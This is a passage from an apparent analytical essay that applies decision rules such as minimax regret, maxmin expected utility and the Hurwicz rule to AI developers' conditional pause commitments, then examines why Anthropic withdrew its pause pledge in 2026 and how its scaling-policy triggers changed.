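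so the developer plans to pause. Once the alarm sounds, continuing is worth 100 × 0.8² = 64, and it continues. Beforehand, the pause made 60 points certain, and the developer valued that certainty highly. After the alarm, the comparison is between a certain 60 and a fairly likely 100.

R. A. Briggs argued in 2015 that violating the sure-thing principle can lead a planner to a dominated strategy in a sequence of choices. If each switch took away 1 point, this developer would go from the plan to continue to the plan to pause and back again. It would finish with 59, 98 or −2, when it could have had 60, 100 or 0. Briggs added that such planners can no longer simplify decisions by ignoring whatever two options have in common.

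Buchak replied that these arguments do not show that her planners are irrational, but she accepted that they reveal some drawbacks of her theory. Here too, the planner ends up with a dominated result only if she does not foresee her second switch. The loss of simplicity remains even if she does foresee it. This loss also affects the Hurwicz rule, which cannot be used to score a tree one branch at a time, and minimax regret, which depends on the whole menu.

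### Two games against a bookie

Perhaps the two rankings answer different questions and so don't need to be reconciled. Grünwald and Halpern (2014), in *Making Decisions Using Sets of Probabilities*, take this view of the minimax criterion and model the planner as playing against a bookie. In their example, a planner must guess whether a light is on, and loses 1 point if she is wrong. The chance that it is on is 2/3. Before she guesses, she sees a signal, but she knows nothing about how it is related to the light.

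Before she sees the signal, her best policy is to guess "on" regardless of what it is, with an expected loss of 1/3. After either signal, the chance that the light is on could be anything from 0 to 1, and the minimax choice is to toss a coin, with an expected loss of 1/2. A right guess always has zero loss, so her loss is also her regret. She knows in advance that she will change her mind whichever signal appears.

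If the bookie must choose the probabilities before the signal, he has to keep the overall chance of "on" at 2/3, so a planner who always guesses "on" has an expected loss of no more than 1/3. If he chooses after the signal, he can pick a model in which this signal means the light is off. The signal informs him too, and may help him more than it helps the planner. Grünwald and Halpern prove that the original plan is part of an equilibrium in the first game, where neither player can do better by changing strategy alone, and that the later choice is part of an equilibrium in the second. They conclude that there is no real inconsistency. The planner should work out which game she is in and play its strategy both before and after the signal.

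They acknowledge that planners seldom face an actual bookie and are usually just preparing for the worst, which makes it harder to say which game is right. The first seems closer to the developer's safety test, because the difficulty of alignment does not depend on the test result and nobody picks the least favourable model after the alarm has sounded. In that case, the developer that planned by minimax expected regret should keep its pause. But to do so, it must still multiply each model's regrets by the chance of an alarm, even though the alarm has already sounded, and a consequentialist would not do that. The second game would fit better if an opponent, such as a saboteur, could react to the alarm.

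### The news that a planner expects

Hill accepts dynamic consistency and consequentialism, and denies that caution about unknown probabilities conflicts with them. Testing for dynamic consistency means comparing a plan with the planner's later preferences in the contingencies for which she made it. Hill thinks theorists have gone wrong by choosing those contingencies themselves instead of asking which ones the planner had in mind.

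His example is an investor in a company that is testing a drug. The drug's performance will be regular, good or bad, and she knows only that "regular" has a chance of 1/3. Asset 1 pays if performance is regular or bad, and asset 2 pays if it is good or bad. The standard argument assumes that she expects to hear whether performance is bad, and nothing else. But she may think that the company could also say nothing. Hill supposes that silence has a chance of 2/3 and that a report of bad performance has a chance between 1/12 and 1/6. If each asset pays 1, their lowest expected payoffs are as follows:

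| | Asset 1 | Asset 2 |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 0.39 | 0.53 |
| After a report of "bad" | 1 | 1 |
| After a report of "not bad" | 0.33 | 0 |
| After silence | 0.33 | 0.67 |

If one asset is at least as good as the other in every contingency she envisages, and better in at least one, dynamic consistency requires her to prefer it at the start. Neither asset meets this condition, because "not bad" favours asset 1 and silence favours asset 2, so her initial preference for asset 2 does not violate dynamic consistency. The example is not fully consistent with its own setup, since the set of models behind these figures lets the chance of regular performance range from about 0.28 to 0.47, when she was supposed to know that it was 1/3. Hill's general result does not depend on these numbers.

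Hill treats free information in a similar way. Suppose the investor already expects to learn whether performance is regular, and someone offers to tell her whether it is bad. If she would receive both reports and is dynamically consistent, she never has a reason to refuse. She may refuse if the new report would replace the one she expected, but then it is not free. Hill's argument requires that her beliefs can change as soon as she accepts the offer, before she has heard anything about the drug. He compares this to insurance, where a buyer should judge the chance of damage given that she is insured. Al-Najjar and Weinstein would presumably object, because they hold that beliefs should change only in response to facts. Hill answers that the investor's choice to learn is itself evidence about what she will later believe.

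Hill's defence works best for a planner whose expectations are vague, but a conditional pause commitment specifies the possible news in advance: the test will sound an alarm or it will not. Hill proves that if a developer using maxmin expected utility expects exactly that news, dynamic consistency requires its set of models to be rectangular. The developer with models A and B was certain that it would hear one of those two results, and its set was not rectangular, so its reversal was a genuine inconsistency by Hill's own definition.

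## Can the rules be repaired, and at what price?

The rules can be repaired in several ways, each of which gives something up. A repair has to change either the ranking at the start or the later one. In the example with models A and B, some repairs make the developer dynamically consistent by changing what it concludes from the alarm, so that it keeps the planned pause. Others do so by changing how it scores plans at the start, so that it never plans to pause.

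### Weighting models by their forecasts

The developer dropped the pause because model B still counted fully after the alarm, even though it had made an alarm unlikely. *Likelihood updating* makes such a model count less. *Weighted Sets of Probabilities and Minimax Weighted Expected Regret* proposes a version in which each model has a weight between 0 and 1. When evidence arrives, the planner conditions each model on it as before, and also multiplies the model's weight by the probability the model had assigned to that evidence. She then divides all the weights by the largest, so that the largest is 1 again. *Minimax weighted expected regret* multiplies a plan's expected regret under each model by that model's weight, and picks the plan whose largest weighted expected regret is smallest.

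Suppose models A and B both start with a weight of 1, and an alarm has probability 0.5 under A and 0.1 under B. After an alarm, their weights are 1 and 0.2.

| After an alarm | Model A (weight 1) | Model B (weight 0.2) | Worst weighted regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause | 40 | 16 | 40 |
| Continue | 60 | 4 | 60 |

The developer now keeps the pause. The scores of 40 and 60 are the pre-test scores of 20 and 30 divided by 0.5, because likelihood updating makes the two models count in the same proportions as they did at the start. The alarm therefore cannot change the order of two plans that have no regret unless it sounds.

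The weights have the same five-to-one ratio as the credences of a planner who initially thought the two models equally likely. That planner would average over the models, whereas this rule uses the worst weighted figure, so it is a compromise between minimax expected regret and expected utility. If the evidence keeps coming from a stable source, such as repeated tosses of one coin, the weight of the most accurate model almost surely tends to 1 and the other weights tend to 0, so a planner who follows the rule ends up maximizing expected utility. The order of the evidence makes no difference. In the cupcake example, the report that the first 990 are good cuts the weight of the ten-breakages model to about 4 × 10⁻²².

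*Weighted Sets of Probabilities and Minimax Weighted Expected Regret* warns that the method is appropriate only if the source of the observations is stable. If someone tosses a different coin each time, past tosses are little help in judging which forecast to trust for the next one. An AI developer that tests one system after another may have the same problem, since a forecasting model that predicted the last system's results may not be reliable for the next.

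Epstein and Schneider proposed a related method that discards every model whose likelihood, relative to that of the best model, does not exceed a threshold. Model B's relative likelihood is 0.2, so the developer discards it and pauses if the threshold is 0.3, but keeps it and continues if the threshold is 0.1. The developer's action therefore depends on a threshold that it has to choose more or less arbitrarily.

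### When the other branch also carries regret

The argument for likelihood updating relied on the plans having no regret in the branch without an alarm, but the repair may still work if they do. In the example with reports X and Y, pausing and continuing both carried regret after either report. Under likelihood updating, the model that predicted the report has weight 1 and the other has weight 1/9. The worst weighted regrets are then 40 for pausing and 60 for continuing, so the developer pauses as planned.

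But this is not guaranteed, as Halpern and Leung show with a counterexample in which the student's exam may be short or long as well as hard or easy. She has two models, weighted 1 and 0.6, and learns after the first day whether the exam is hard.

| | Hard, short | Hard, long | Easy, short | Easy, long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance under model 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Chance under model 2 | 0 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
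| Regret of playing, then studying | 1 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| Regret of playing on both days | 0 | 3 | 0 | 3 |

(Halpern and Leung print 0.2 instead of 1/3, which is the chance already multiplied by the weight, and do not label the last two rows. The reversal they report follows if those rows are regrets.) The worst weighted regrets are:

| | At the start | After "hard" | After "easy" |
|---|---|---|---|
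| Play, then study | 1 | 1 | 2.5 |
| Play on both days | 1.2 | 0.6 | 1.5 |

The student plans to play on the first day and study on the second, but plays again whatever she learns. At the start, playing on both days looks bad because its weighted regret under model 2 is 0.6 from hard exams plus another 0.6 from easy ones. Once she knows which kind of exam it is, only one of these counts. Playing and then studying also has regret in both cases, but the hard-exam regret comes from model 1 and the easy-exam regret from model 2, so the two are never added together under a single model. Likelihood updating itself causes part of the reversal. If the student had kept the weights at 1 and 0.6, then after learning the exam was hard she would have compared a regret of 1 for studying with 1.8 for playing, and stuck to her plan.

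The failure can also favor caution. Suppose the developer's two plans earn only 40 if there is no alarm. Suppose also that a reckless third plan, releasing the system untested, would earn 100 in that case and −100 in the states that would have set off an alarm. The developer rejects this plan because its worst expected regret is 100, but its availability still gives each of the other two plans a regret of 60 when there is no alarm.

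| Before the test | Model A | Model B | Worst expected regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause on an alarm | 50 | 62 | 62 |
| Continue on an alarm | 60 | 56 | 60 |

The developer now plans to continue. After an alarm, likelihood updating gives 40 for pausing and 60 for continuing, as before, so the developer pauses instead. Prior-by-prior updating would have given 80 and 60, and the developer would have continued as planned.

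### Separability

Halpern and Leung identify the condition that rules out such cases, which they call *separability*. Suppose the news will be either E or not E. Write w for the weight of a model, P for the probabilities it assigns, R(f) for the worst weighted regret of plan f at the start, and R(f after E) for its worst weighted regret once the planner has updated on E. Separability requires that, for every plan f,

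R(f) = the highest, over all models, of w × [P(E) × R(f after E) + P(not E) × R(f after not E)].

So the planner can work out a plan's score from its scores in the two branches, even if different models produce the worst case in each. A second clause requires every branch to matter. If f has some regret after E, R(f) must be higher than the formula gives with that regret set to zero. The same two requirements apply at later points, when the planner has already learned something and expects to learn more.

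In the counterexample, the formula gives 1.2 for playing and then studying, and 0.72 for playing on both days. The true scores at the start are 1 and 1.2, respectively, so the student's two branch scores imply the opposite of her initial ranking.

Halpern and Leung prove that if the set of weighted models is closed (a technical condition), separability holds exactly when the planner's choices satisfy a set of consistency axioms in every decision problem. With a fixed menu, these axioms guarantee that no reversal occurs. To be sure of avoiding reversals, the planner must therefore keep forgone options on the menu and have beliefs that satisfy separability. A single model always satisfies it. Halpern and Leung acknowledge that separability is hard to check for larger sets, and they offer a more concrete condition on the models, which generalizes rectangularity to weighted sets.

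### Choosing the update to fit the plan

Another approach is to take the plan as given and update beliefs so that the planner is still willing to follow it. In *Updating preferences with multiple priors*, Hanany and Klibanoff (2007) do this for maxmin expected utility by applying Bayes' rule to only some of the planner's models. The selection depends on her preferences, the news and the choice problem, including the options she had. Hanany and Klibanoff describe their rules as the first to reconcile people's typical caution about unknown odds with dynamic consistency for any news the planner had not ruled out. In *Updating Ambiguity Averse Preferences* (2009), they extend the approach to other decision rules, including minimax regret with several models. In *Dynamically Consistent Updating of Multiple Prior Beliefs*, Hanany, Klibanoff and Marom (2011) supply algorithms for the maxmin case,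 which they call easy to implement.

In the original alarm example, the developer could stick to its plan to pause by dropping model B after the alarm and updating only model A. Pausing then has an expected regret of 40, and continuing has 60. When the menu also includes the reckless plan, the developer plans to continue instead. Dropping model B after the alarm would make it want to pause, so it must keep model B to stick to this plan.

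The alarm, the two models and the payoffs after an alarm are the same in both cases, but the developer judges the alarm's reliability differently because of what it would have earned if the alarm had stayed silent. Anyone who agrees with Al-Najjar and Weinstein that beliefs should change only in response to facts will find this hard to accept. A defender can reply that the models the developer keeps are a way to carry out a plan and do not represent its beliefs. That reply makes the repair similar to resolute choice and open to the same objection. The repair also preserves the plan whether or not the plan is good.

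### The prior behind a minimax plan

The economists Cheaheon Lim and Yechan Park suggest a way to tell when a plan deserves such protection. In *Dynamically Consistent Statistical Decisions*, they study planners who choose, before seeing any data, a rule for what to do after each possible result. Like Grünwald and Halpern, they treat the minimax criterion as a game in which Nature, in the bookie's role, picks a prior over the states. At an equilibrium, Nature picks a *least favourable prior*, and the minimax rule also maximizes expected utility for someone who holds that prior. By the argument for Bayesian planners, what the rule prescribes is then still optimal for that person after updating on the data, except perhaps after data to which the prior gave zero probability.

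In the original alarm example, the least favourable prior puts all the probability on model A, so updating it supports the pause. But a least favourable prior depends on the criterion and the rules available to the planner, not on what she believed beforehand. Lim and Park therefore propose asking whether a reasonable person who had seen the data would act as if she held the updated prior.

They apply it to a case from the economist Jörg Stoye. A planner must choose between an old and a new treatment on the basis of 1,100 observations, with a fair coin deciding who gets which. The old treatment went to 1,000 people and succeeded for 550 of them. The new one went to 100 people and succeeded for 99. The minimax-regret rule calculates

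100 × (0.99 − 0.5) − 1,000 × (0.55 − 0.5) = 49 − 50 = −1,

and because the result is negative, it selects the old treatment.

The rule in effect counts each success of the new treatment and each failure of the old one as a vote for the new treatment, giving 99 + 450 = 549 votes. It counts the other outcomes as votes for the old treatment, giving 550 + 1 = 551. Lim and Park show that every least favourable prior here assigns probability 1 to a difference of about 0.023 between the two success rates. The observed difference is 0.44, with a standard error of about 0.019, so no sensible reader of the data would accept the updated prior. A planner who had adopted the rule would have good reason to abandon it.

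The case is extreme. A fair coin would almost never divide 1,100 people so unevenly, and a rule can perform well on average while handling such a division badly. But Lim and Park find milder versions in real data. In an experiment by Bursztyn and colleagues, a random half of 500 Saudi men learned how many other men supported women working outside the home. All the men could then sign their wives up for a job-matching service. In one subgroup, 7 of the 30 men who received the information did so, against 1 of the 16 who did not receive it. The difference is significant at the 5% level in a conventional one-sided test, but the minimax-regret rule would withhold the information, by 24 votes to 22.

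This suggests that reversals are not always a defect to eliminate. If the updated prior is absurd, the problem lies in the plan. In the alarm example, the updated prior is model A, which predicted the alarm better than its rival, so the pause passes the test.

### Adding the missing models

The approaches so far try to bring the later ranking into line with the plan. Rectangularity works from the other end. The condition comes from a 2003 paper by Epstein and Schneider on maxmin expected utility, and Hayashi shows that it plays the same role for minimax expected regret. To make its set rectangular, the developer with models A and B must add the two missing combinations of a forecast of the news with a forecast of what follows:

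| | Model A | Alarms as common as in A, as unreliable as in B | Alarms as rare as in B, as reliable as in A | Model B | Worst expected regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of an alarm | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.1 | |
| Chance that an alarm is true | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.2 | |
| Pause on an alarm | 20 | 40 | 4 | 8 | 40 |
| Continue on an alarm | 30 | 10 | 6 | 2 | 30 |

Before the test, the developer now ranks continuing first. After an alarm, prior-by-prior updating still gives 80 for pausing and 60 for continuing, so continuing ranks first then too. The developer's choices are consistent again because it never plans to pause.

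In general, a rectangular set satisfies the separability formula with all weights equal to 1. The formula can take the worst forecast for each branch separately because some model in the set combines those forecasts. Every model must also give each possible piece of news a positive probability, so that an improvement in any branch lowers a plan's score.

The added models can contradict what the planner knows. In Siniscalchi's urn, she knows that 30 of the 90 balls are amber. If she expects to hear whether the ball is green, a rectangular set must allow anything from 10 to 90 amber balls. The lowest expected payoff then falls from 2/3 to 0 for planning to bet on blue and stays at 1/3 for planning to bet on amber. She bets on amber throughout, but only by treating the number of amber balls as unknown. The developer that expects report X or report Y has a similar problem. Both of its models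 put the overall chance of danger at 0.55, but the rectangular set includes a model in which the chance is 0.1 after either report. With that set, the worst expected regrets at the start become 90 for pausing and 60 for continuing.

Rectangularity also depends on what the planner expects to learn. A set can be rectangular for one test but not for another, so she has to know in advance what news might arrive and when. *Updating Ambiguity Averse Preferences* notes that Epstein and Schneider needed this restriction because their stronger notion of dynamic consistency would otherwise have forced her to use expected utility. Halpern and Leung note that rectangularity often fails in practice.

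### One forecast of the data

Lim and Park propose a repair that is partly Bayesian. The planner needs a single forecast of the data, which assigns a probability to each possible result. She doesn't need a prior over the states. She also specifies which beliefs she would consider after each result, perhaps those that fit a statistical confidence region. A plan's score is

the sum, over all results, of the forecast probability of the result × the worst expected regret of the planned action after that result.

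Each result has its own term, so the planner gets the lowest total by choosing the action with the lowest worst-case regret after each result. She will make the same choice when the result arrives, so she never reverses her plan. This is equivalent to using a rectangular set in which all the models share the same probabilities for the results.

Lim and Park argue that a forecast of the data is easier to supply than a prior. An economist evaluating a cash-transfer programme may have no prior over the ways people could respond to it, but she may know from earlier studies what results to expect. Likewise, a developer might know how often tests like its own sound an alarm but have no idea how hard alignment is.

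This alone does not make the developer plan to pause. If it still thinks the chance that an alarm is true could be 0.6 or 0.2, the worst expected regret after an alarm is 80 for pausing and 60 for continuing, so it will plan to continue whatever probability it gives to an alarm. That probability affects only what the developer decides before the test, such as whether to build the system. To plan a pause and carry it out, the developer needs grounds for ruling out the 0.2 chance.

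### Full consistency and the menu

None of these changes in belief deals with a shrinking menu. Hayashi proves that a planner who looks only ahead and wants no reversals, whether from news or from a shrinking menu, must give up menu dependence. After the first step, if she would choose an option from a larger menu, she must still be willing to choose it from any smaller menu that contains it. The proof adds news to Hammond's two-step argument and, like that argument, does not use regret.

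For minimax expected regret, this leaves very little room for several models. The planner may have more than one forecast of the first piece of news but must have a single probability for everything after it. A developer could be unsure whether alarms are common or rare, but it would need one probability that an alarm is true, and it would pause exactly when that probability was above 1/2. By contrast, Lim and Park's planner has one forecast of the news and can have many views of what it means.

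Keeping forgone options on the menu avoids this result, because the planner then no longer looks only ahead. One of Hayashi's other rules shows what she could do with that freedom. It uses a single probability for each state, but raises each regret to a power a before averaging, so that with a above 1, large regrets count for more than their share. Hayashi proves that news never reverses this rule if the planner updates by Bayes' rule and keeps a constant. In the three-plan example, suppose that the developer thinks alignment equally likely to be hard or easy and squares its regrets:

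| | Pause now | Build then pause | Build through |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 1,512.5 | 1,250 | 1,800 |
| After the build, remaining plans only | n/a | 800 | 450 |
| After the build, "pause now" still on the menu | n/a | 1,250 | 1,800 |

Under the repaired rule, the developer plans to pause later and keeps to that plan as long as "pause now" stays on the menu. No expected-utility developer would choose this plan with these payoffs. The repair requires the developer to settle on a probability, which they adopted minimax regret to avoid.

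### Repairing the Hurwicz rule

Keeping forgone options on the menu doesn't repair the Hurwicz rule. In *Dynamically Consistent Alpha-Maxmin Expected Utility* (2020), Patrick Beissner, Qian Lin and Frank Riedel instead build a recursive version of α-maxmin. The ordinary version applies α once, to the highest and lowest expected payoffs of a whole plan, while the recursive version applies it at each step, working backward from the end. In continuous time, the planner mixes the best and worst cases over each instant.

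The plain Hurwicz rule shows what this does to a pause. In the example with no alarm, a false alarm and a true alarm, working backward raised the score of "build through" from 50 to 65 at α = 0.5, and the recursive rule adopts that higher score:

| Plan | Scored all at once | Scored recursively |
|---|---|---|
| Pause now | 55 | 55 |
| Build, pause on alarm | 60 | 60 |
| Build through | 50 | 65 |

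The developer no longer reverses its plan, because it intends from the outset to ignore the alarm. With models J and K, the recursive scores are 76 for the plan to pause on an alarm and 79 for the plan to continue, so the developer again plans to ignore the alarm.

The recursive scores also depend on when news arrives, even if nobody will act on it. Without a test, building through scores 50, so the developer pauses now, which scores 55. With a test planned, building through scores 65, so the developer builds, even though it would continue whatever the test showed. A sophisticated developer using the ordinary Hurwicz rule would pause at once in both cases. The recursive rule makes this developer consistent, but also less cautious when a test is planned.

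The table compares the repairs. The last column shows what happens to the planned pause in the example with models A and B, except in the last row, which uses the Hurwicz example.

| Repair | What it guarantees | Price | Planned pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep forgone options on the menu (Halpern and Leung) | No reversal while nothing is learned | Choices depend on options that are gone | Still dropped |
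| Likelihood updating (Halpern and Leung) | No reversal if the menu is fixed and separability holds | Needs a stable source of evidence, and can cause new reversals if separability fails | Kept |
| Updating that protects the plan (Hanany and Klibanoff) | The chosen plan stays best after any news not ruled out beforehand | Conclusions from the same evidence vary with the plan and the menu | Kept |
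| A rectangular set of models (Hayashi, for regret) | News causes no reversal | Adds models that may contradict known facts, and needs a known schedule of news | Never made |
| One forecast of the data (Lim and Park) | The planned action is best after every result | Needs a settled forecast of the evidence | Never made, unless the developer can exclude model B's view of alarms |
| Full consistency without forgone options (Hayashi) | No reversal from news or a shrinking menu | Expected utility at every point after the first | Made and kept only if an alarm is more likely true than false |
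| Recursive α-maxmin (Beissner, Lin and Riedel) | No reversal | Scores depend on the timing of news, even news that changes no action | Never made |

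## Have AI developers' pause commitments been reversed in this way?

AI developers have weakened pause commitments. The clearest case is Anthropic, which in February 2026 withdrew its promise to pause if its safeguards fell behind its models. It is harder to establish whether a rule like minimax regret or the Hurwicz rule played a part, because developers do not publish the rule by which they rank their plans, the menu of plans they compare, or their payoffs. Attributing a dropped pause commitment to one of these rules is therefore an interpretation. It is still possible to compare the reasons a company gave with the reasons each explanation would need.

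### What the developers promised

Most of these promises are *if-then commitments*, which Holden Karnofsky, a writer on AI risk, described in two 2024 papers for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank. *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) presents them as a way to prepare, without slowing the technology unnecessarily, for dangers that AI models did not yet pose. The second paper, Karnofsky (2024), gives the general form: if a model has capability X, "risk mitigations Y must be in place", and the developer will delay deployment if necessary.

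Sixteen companies made a promise of this kind at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI among them. The companies agreed to define thresholds beyond which a severe risk would be intolerable. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Seoul Summit* quotes the strongest clause, under which they would "not develop or deploy a model or system at all" if mitigations could not keep the risk below the thresholds. The UK government described this as a promise for extreme cases. The thresholds did not exist yet, and the companies had until a summit in France in early 2025 to set them.

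The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, tied the company's progress to "AI Safety Levels", which set out the safeguards that more capable models would need. Its most important clause, quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*, required Anthropic to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if it scaled faster than it could follow its safety procedures. Version 2.0, from October 2024, kept the commitment not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards.

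Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July 2026, promises a delay in only two situations. Both concern "highly capable" models, meaning models that could either replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost or dramatically accelerate AI progress.

- Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon develop one. It will then delay development and deployment as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained. The promise lapses if the company no longer believes it has "a significant lead".
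- Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make that argument. It will then delay as needed until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs.

Neither promise applies if a careless competitor is close behind. Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" a pause in other cases. The policy is easy to revise. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose a change, and the board approves it after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body. The company must publish the new text by the day it takes effect but does not have to give advance notice.

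OpenAI's equivalent is its Preparedness Framework, which it revised in April 2025. The framework distinguishes "High" from "Critical" capabilities, and requires safeguards for Critical models during development as well as before release. It also allows OpenAI to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risks had changed, and would publicly acknowledge the adjustment.

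Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework is less definite. The first version, from May 2024, provided for pausing development or deployment if a model reached a warning threshold before its mitigations were ready, but it allowed other measures instead. The February 2025 version added that the company's adoption of its own protocols may depend on whether other developers adopt similar ones.

All three companies have thus included a clause that lets them out of their commitments depending on what their rivals do. A developer that uses such a clause is still following its plan, unlike one that removes a promise that had no such clause.

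### Four explanations of a dropped pause

A developer may drop a pause because it has learned something its plan did not account for. In the three-plan example, a developer that maximizes expected utility and has already built its system pauses only if the probability that alignment is hard is above 4/7. If that probability is 0.65, the developer intends to pause, but if an unexpected research result then lowers it to 0.5, the developer continues.

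The payoffs can change while the beliefs stay the same. Suppose rivals turn out to be willing to build regardless of what this developer does, so that a pause is worth only 10 instead of 30 if alignment is hard. With the probability still at 0.65, pausing is then worth 27.5 and building through is worth 35. The developer again carries on, and its decision rule is not at fault here either.

Other people's choices can also undo a plan, even when nothing surprising has happened. The economists Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott showed this in their 1977 paper on economic policy, *Rules Rather than Discretion*. In one of their examples, a government wants nobody to live on a flood plain and says it will not build dams there. People realize that the government will want to protect the houses once there are enough of them, so they build the houses, and the government then builds the dams.

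The government in this story may be maximizing expected utility throughout. The proof that such a planner never reverses a plan does not apply here, because it assumes a single planner facing states that do not depend on what anyone expects her to do. On the flood plain, people decide where to build based on what they expect the government to do later. By the time the government has to decide about the dams, its announcement can no longer influence where they build.

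A pledge to pause can go wrong in the same way. It may win recruits, public trust or restraint from competitors when the developer makes it. By the time the pause falls due, the developer has either received these benefits or failed to get them, and what remains is mostly the cost of pausing. Rivals who foresee this will discount the pledge from the beginning. (The developer may still keep its word to protect its reputation for the next promise.)

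The last two explanations do concern the decision rule. A regret-minimizer can drop a pause because it no longer compares its remaining options with those it has given up. A Hurwicz planner can drop one because a warning has ruled out the state in which a plan had its best or worst payoff.

| Explanation | What would support it | Would an expected-utility developer also revise? |
|---|---|---|
| New evidence | A finding about the danger or the safeguards that the plan did not provide for | Yes |
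| Changed payoffs or rivals | Reasons that concern competitors, regulation, or benefits the pledge has already brought | Yes |
| Lost options | The pause ranks first again once earlier options go back into the comparison, with beliefs and payoffs unchanged | No |
| Excluded states | The pause ranks first again once the excluded cases go back in, with everything else unchanged | No |

An outsider can look for the first two in public statements. Checking the other two requires the developer's own figures, because someone has to repeat the comparison with the missing options or states restored. Leaving past choices out of a company's argument isn't enough to establish this kind of reversal, because an expected-utility planner also leaves them out, and doing so doesn't change her ranking.

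### The pledge that Anthropic withdrew

On February 10, 2026, Anthropic announced that its new model, Claude Opus 4.6, did not cross the AI R&D-4 threshold. Crossing it would have required the company to explain the main risks of its models pursuing misaligned goals and how it had dealt with them. According to the revision history on its website (Anthropic, 2026), the company also warned that day that confidently ruling out the threshold was becoming harder and required more subjective assessments than it would have liked.

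Version 3.0 of the policy, released two weeks later on February 24, omitted the pledge. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis published by the research organization GovAI, Williams and Freund call this version the most significant update to the policy so far. Anthropic had determined that Opus 4.6 had not crossed the AI R&D-4 threshold, so no pause was due yet, and the company withdrew the plan while it could still have carried it out. This counts as a reversal in the sense used so far, but it doesn't show what caused the reversal.

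Anthropic (2026) said in its announcement that the rewrite would reinforce what had worked and make its decisions more transparent. The main reason, set out in version 3.4 of the policy, is a collective action problem. If one developer pauses while others go on without strong protections, the least careful developers set the pace and the one that paused loses its ability to do safety research, which could make the world less safe. According to Firstpost, Anthropic also told Business Insider that it was responding to "heightened competition" and the lack of effective regulation.

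These reasons concern rivals and payoffs. Anthropic also gives a reason that is closer to new evidence. It had found fixed lists of controls too rigid for future models, and now prefers to ask what argument for safety a developer should be able to make. This explains why Anthropic dropped the lists but not why it dropped the pledge, since it could have promised to pause whenever it lacked a strong argument for safety. It still promises this for the case in which it has a clear lead.

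The explanation from competition also has a difficulty, because Anthropic already had strong competitors when it made the pledge in September 2023. In version 3.4 of the policy, Anthropic says that the situation in which a lone pause would make the world less safe "has not yet arisen" but looks likely enough to prepare for. On this account, only its forecast of how others would behave had changed. A developer that had taken careless rivals seriously in 2023 would have written the exception then. A commenter under *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post on the forum LessWrong that defends the rewrite, likewise argues that if the promise had always depended on what others did, the policy could have said so. The commenter calls the move from an unconditional promise to a conditional one "massive".

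Other critics have gone further. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, by the blogger thezvi, reports that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely think it broke its commitments, and that some now consider such promises from any AI company worthless. Thezvi also asks why anyone else should make the commitment if Anthropic can't. Anthropic can answer that it always called the policy a "living document". But readers took the pledge as a limit on what the company would do under pressure, so it is worth little to them if the company can lift it at that point.

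Kydland and Prescott's argument fits part of this history. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive describes how he expects good practices to spread (Amodei, 2026). He writes that many recruits joined because the company was known for some responsible practice, and that competitors took an interest in the practice after a few recruits told them so. A pledge to pause can bring in recruits for years before the company has to pause, and a promise is hard to keep when its benefits come first. The essay does not suggest that Anthropic made the pledge to attract recruits or withdrew it because the benefits had come.

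Lost options could have played a part. Anthropic's argument starts from its position as one of the leading developers and compares stopping alone with going on. It leaves out the option of never having entered the race. Amodei recalls asking himself, before Anthropic existed, whether to work on AI at all, but he treats the question as settled. A regret-minimizer in this position might well rank pausing lower than before because an earlier alternative was no longer available. Showing that this happened would require knowing how Anthropic ranked its plans in 2023, and that pausing would come out ahead again if the old alternative still counted. No published document contains that comparison.

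The Hurwicz rule fits only superficially. Amodei objects to stopping AI development because authoritarian countries might build it first and because its benefits are great, which resembles weighing a worst case against a best one. But he also says he believes AI can be built safely, and an expected-utility planner could give all three reasons. A Hurwicz reversal also requires news that rules out whichever state of the world had made the pause rank higher, and Anthropic cites no such news in its reasons for version 3.0.

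The best-supported explanation is therefore that payoffs and rivals changed, though most of the support comes from the company, which has an obvious interest in placing the cause outside its control.

### Triggers that move

A developer can keep a pause clause but make a pause less likely by changing what triggers it. Anthropic's changelog lists several such changes and the reasons for them. In October 2024, the company decided that a model's ability to replicate and adapt on its own would prompt further tests instead of automatically triggering stronger safeguards. It had concluded that the ability levels it first had in mind did not require those safeguards. In the same revision, it lengthened the interval between full evaluations from three months to six because the shorter interval had led teams to test often at the expense of quality. Its own review had found that its most recent evaluations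 were three days late.

These changes look like lessons from experience, and an expected-utility developer might have made them too. Other revisions tightened the policy. In April 2026, for example, version 3.2 let the trust request outside reviews of the company's risk reports and approve the reviewers. Anthropic also says it will try not to lower its published safety goals merely because it cannot meet them. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that the company met one goal, on finding weaknesses in its own safeguards, almost three months early.

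The most important trigger is the one for automated AI research, since both promises of delay now depend on it. One way to meet it is for the rate of AI progress to double. Anthropic measures this against the rate it would expect and against the fastest rate it saw over at least three generations of models before AI contributed much to the work. It must also be plausible that automation caused much of the doubling and that progress will speed up further. In July 2026 Anthropic specified that a constant or slowing rate of progress would not count, even if progress would have been far slower without AI. It argued that such a trend might just continue.

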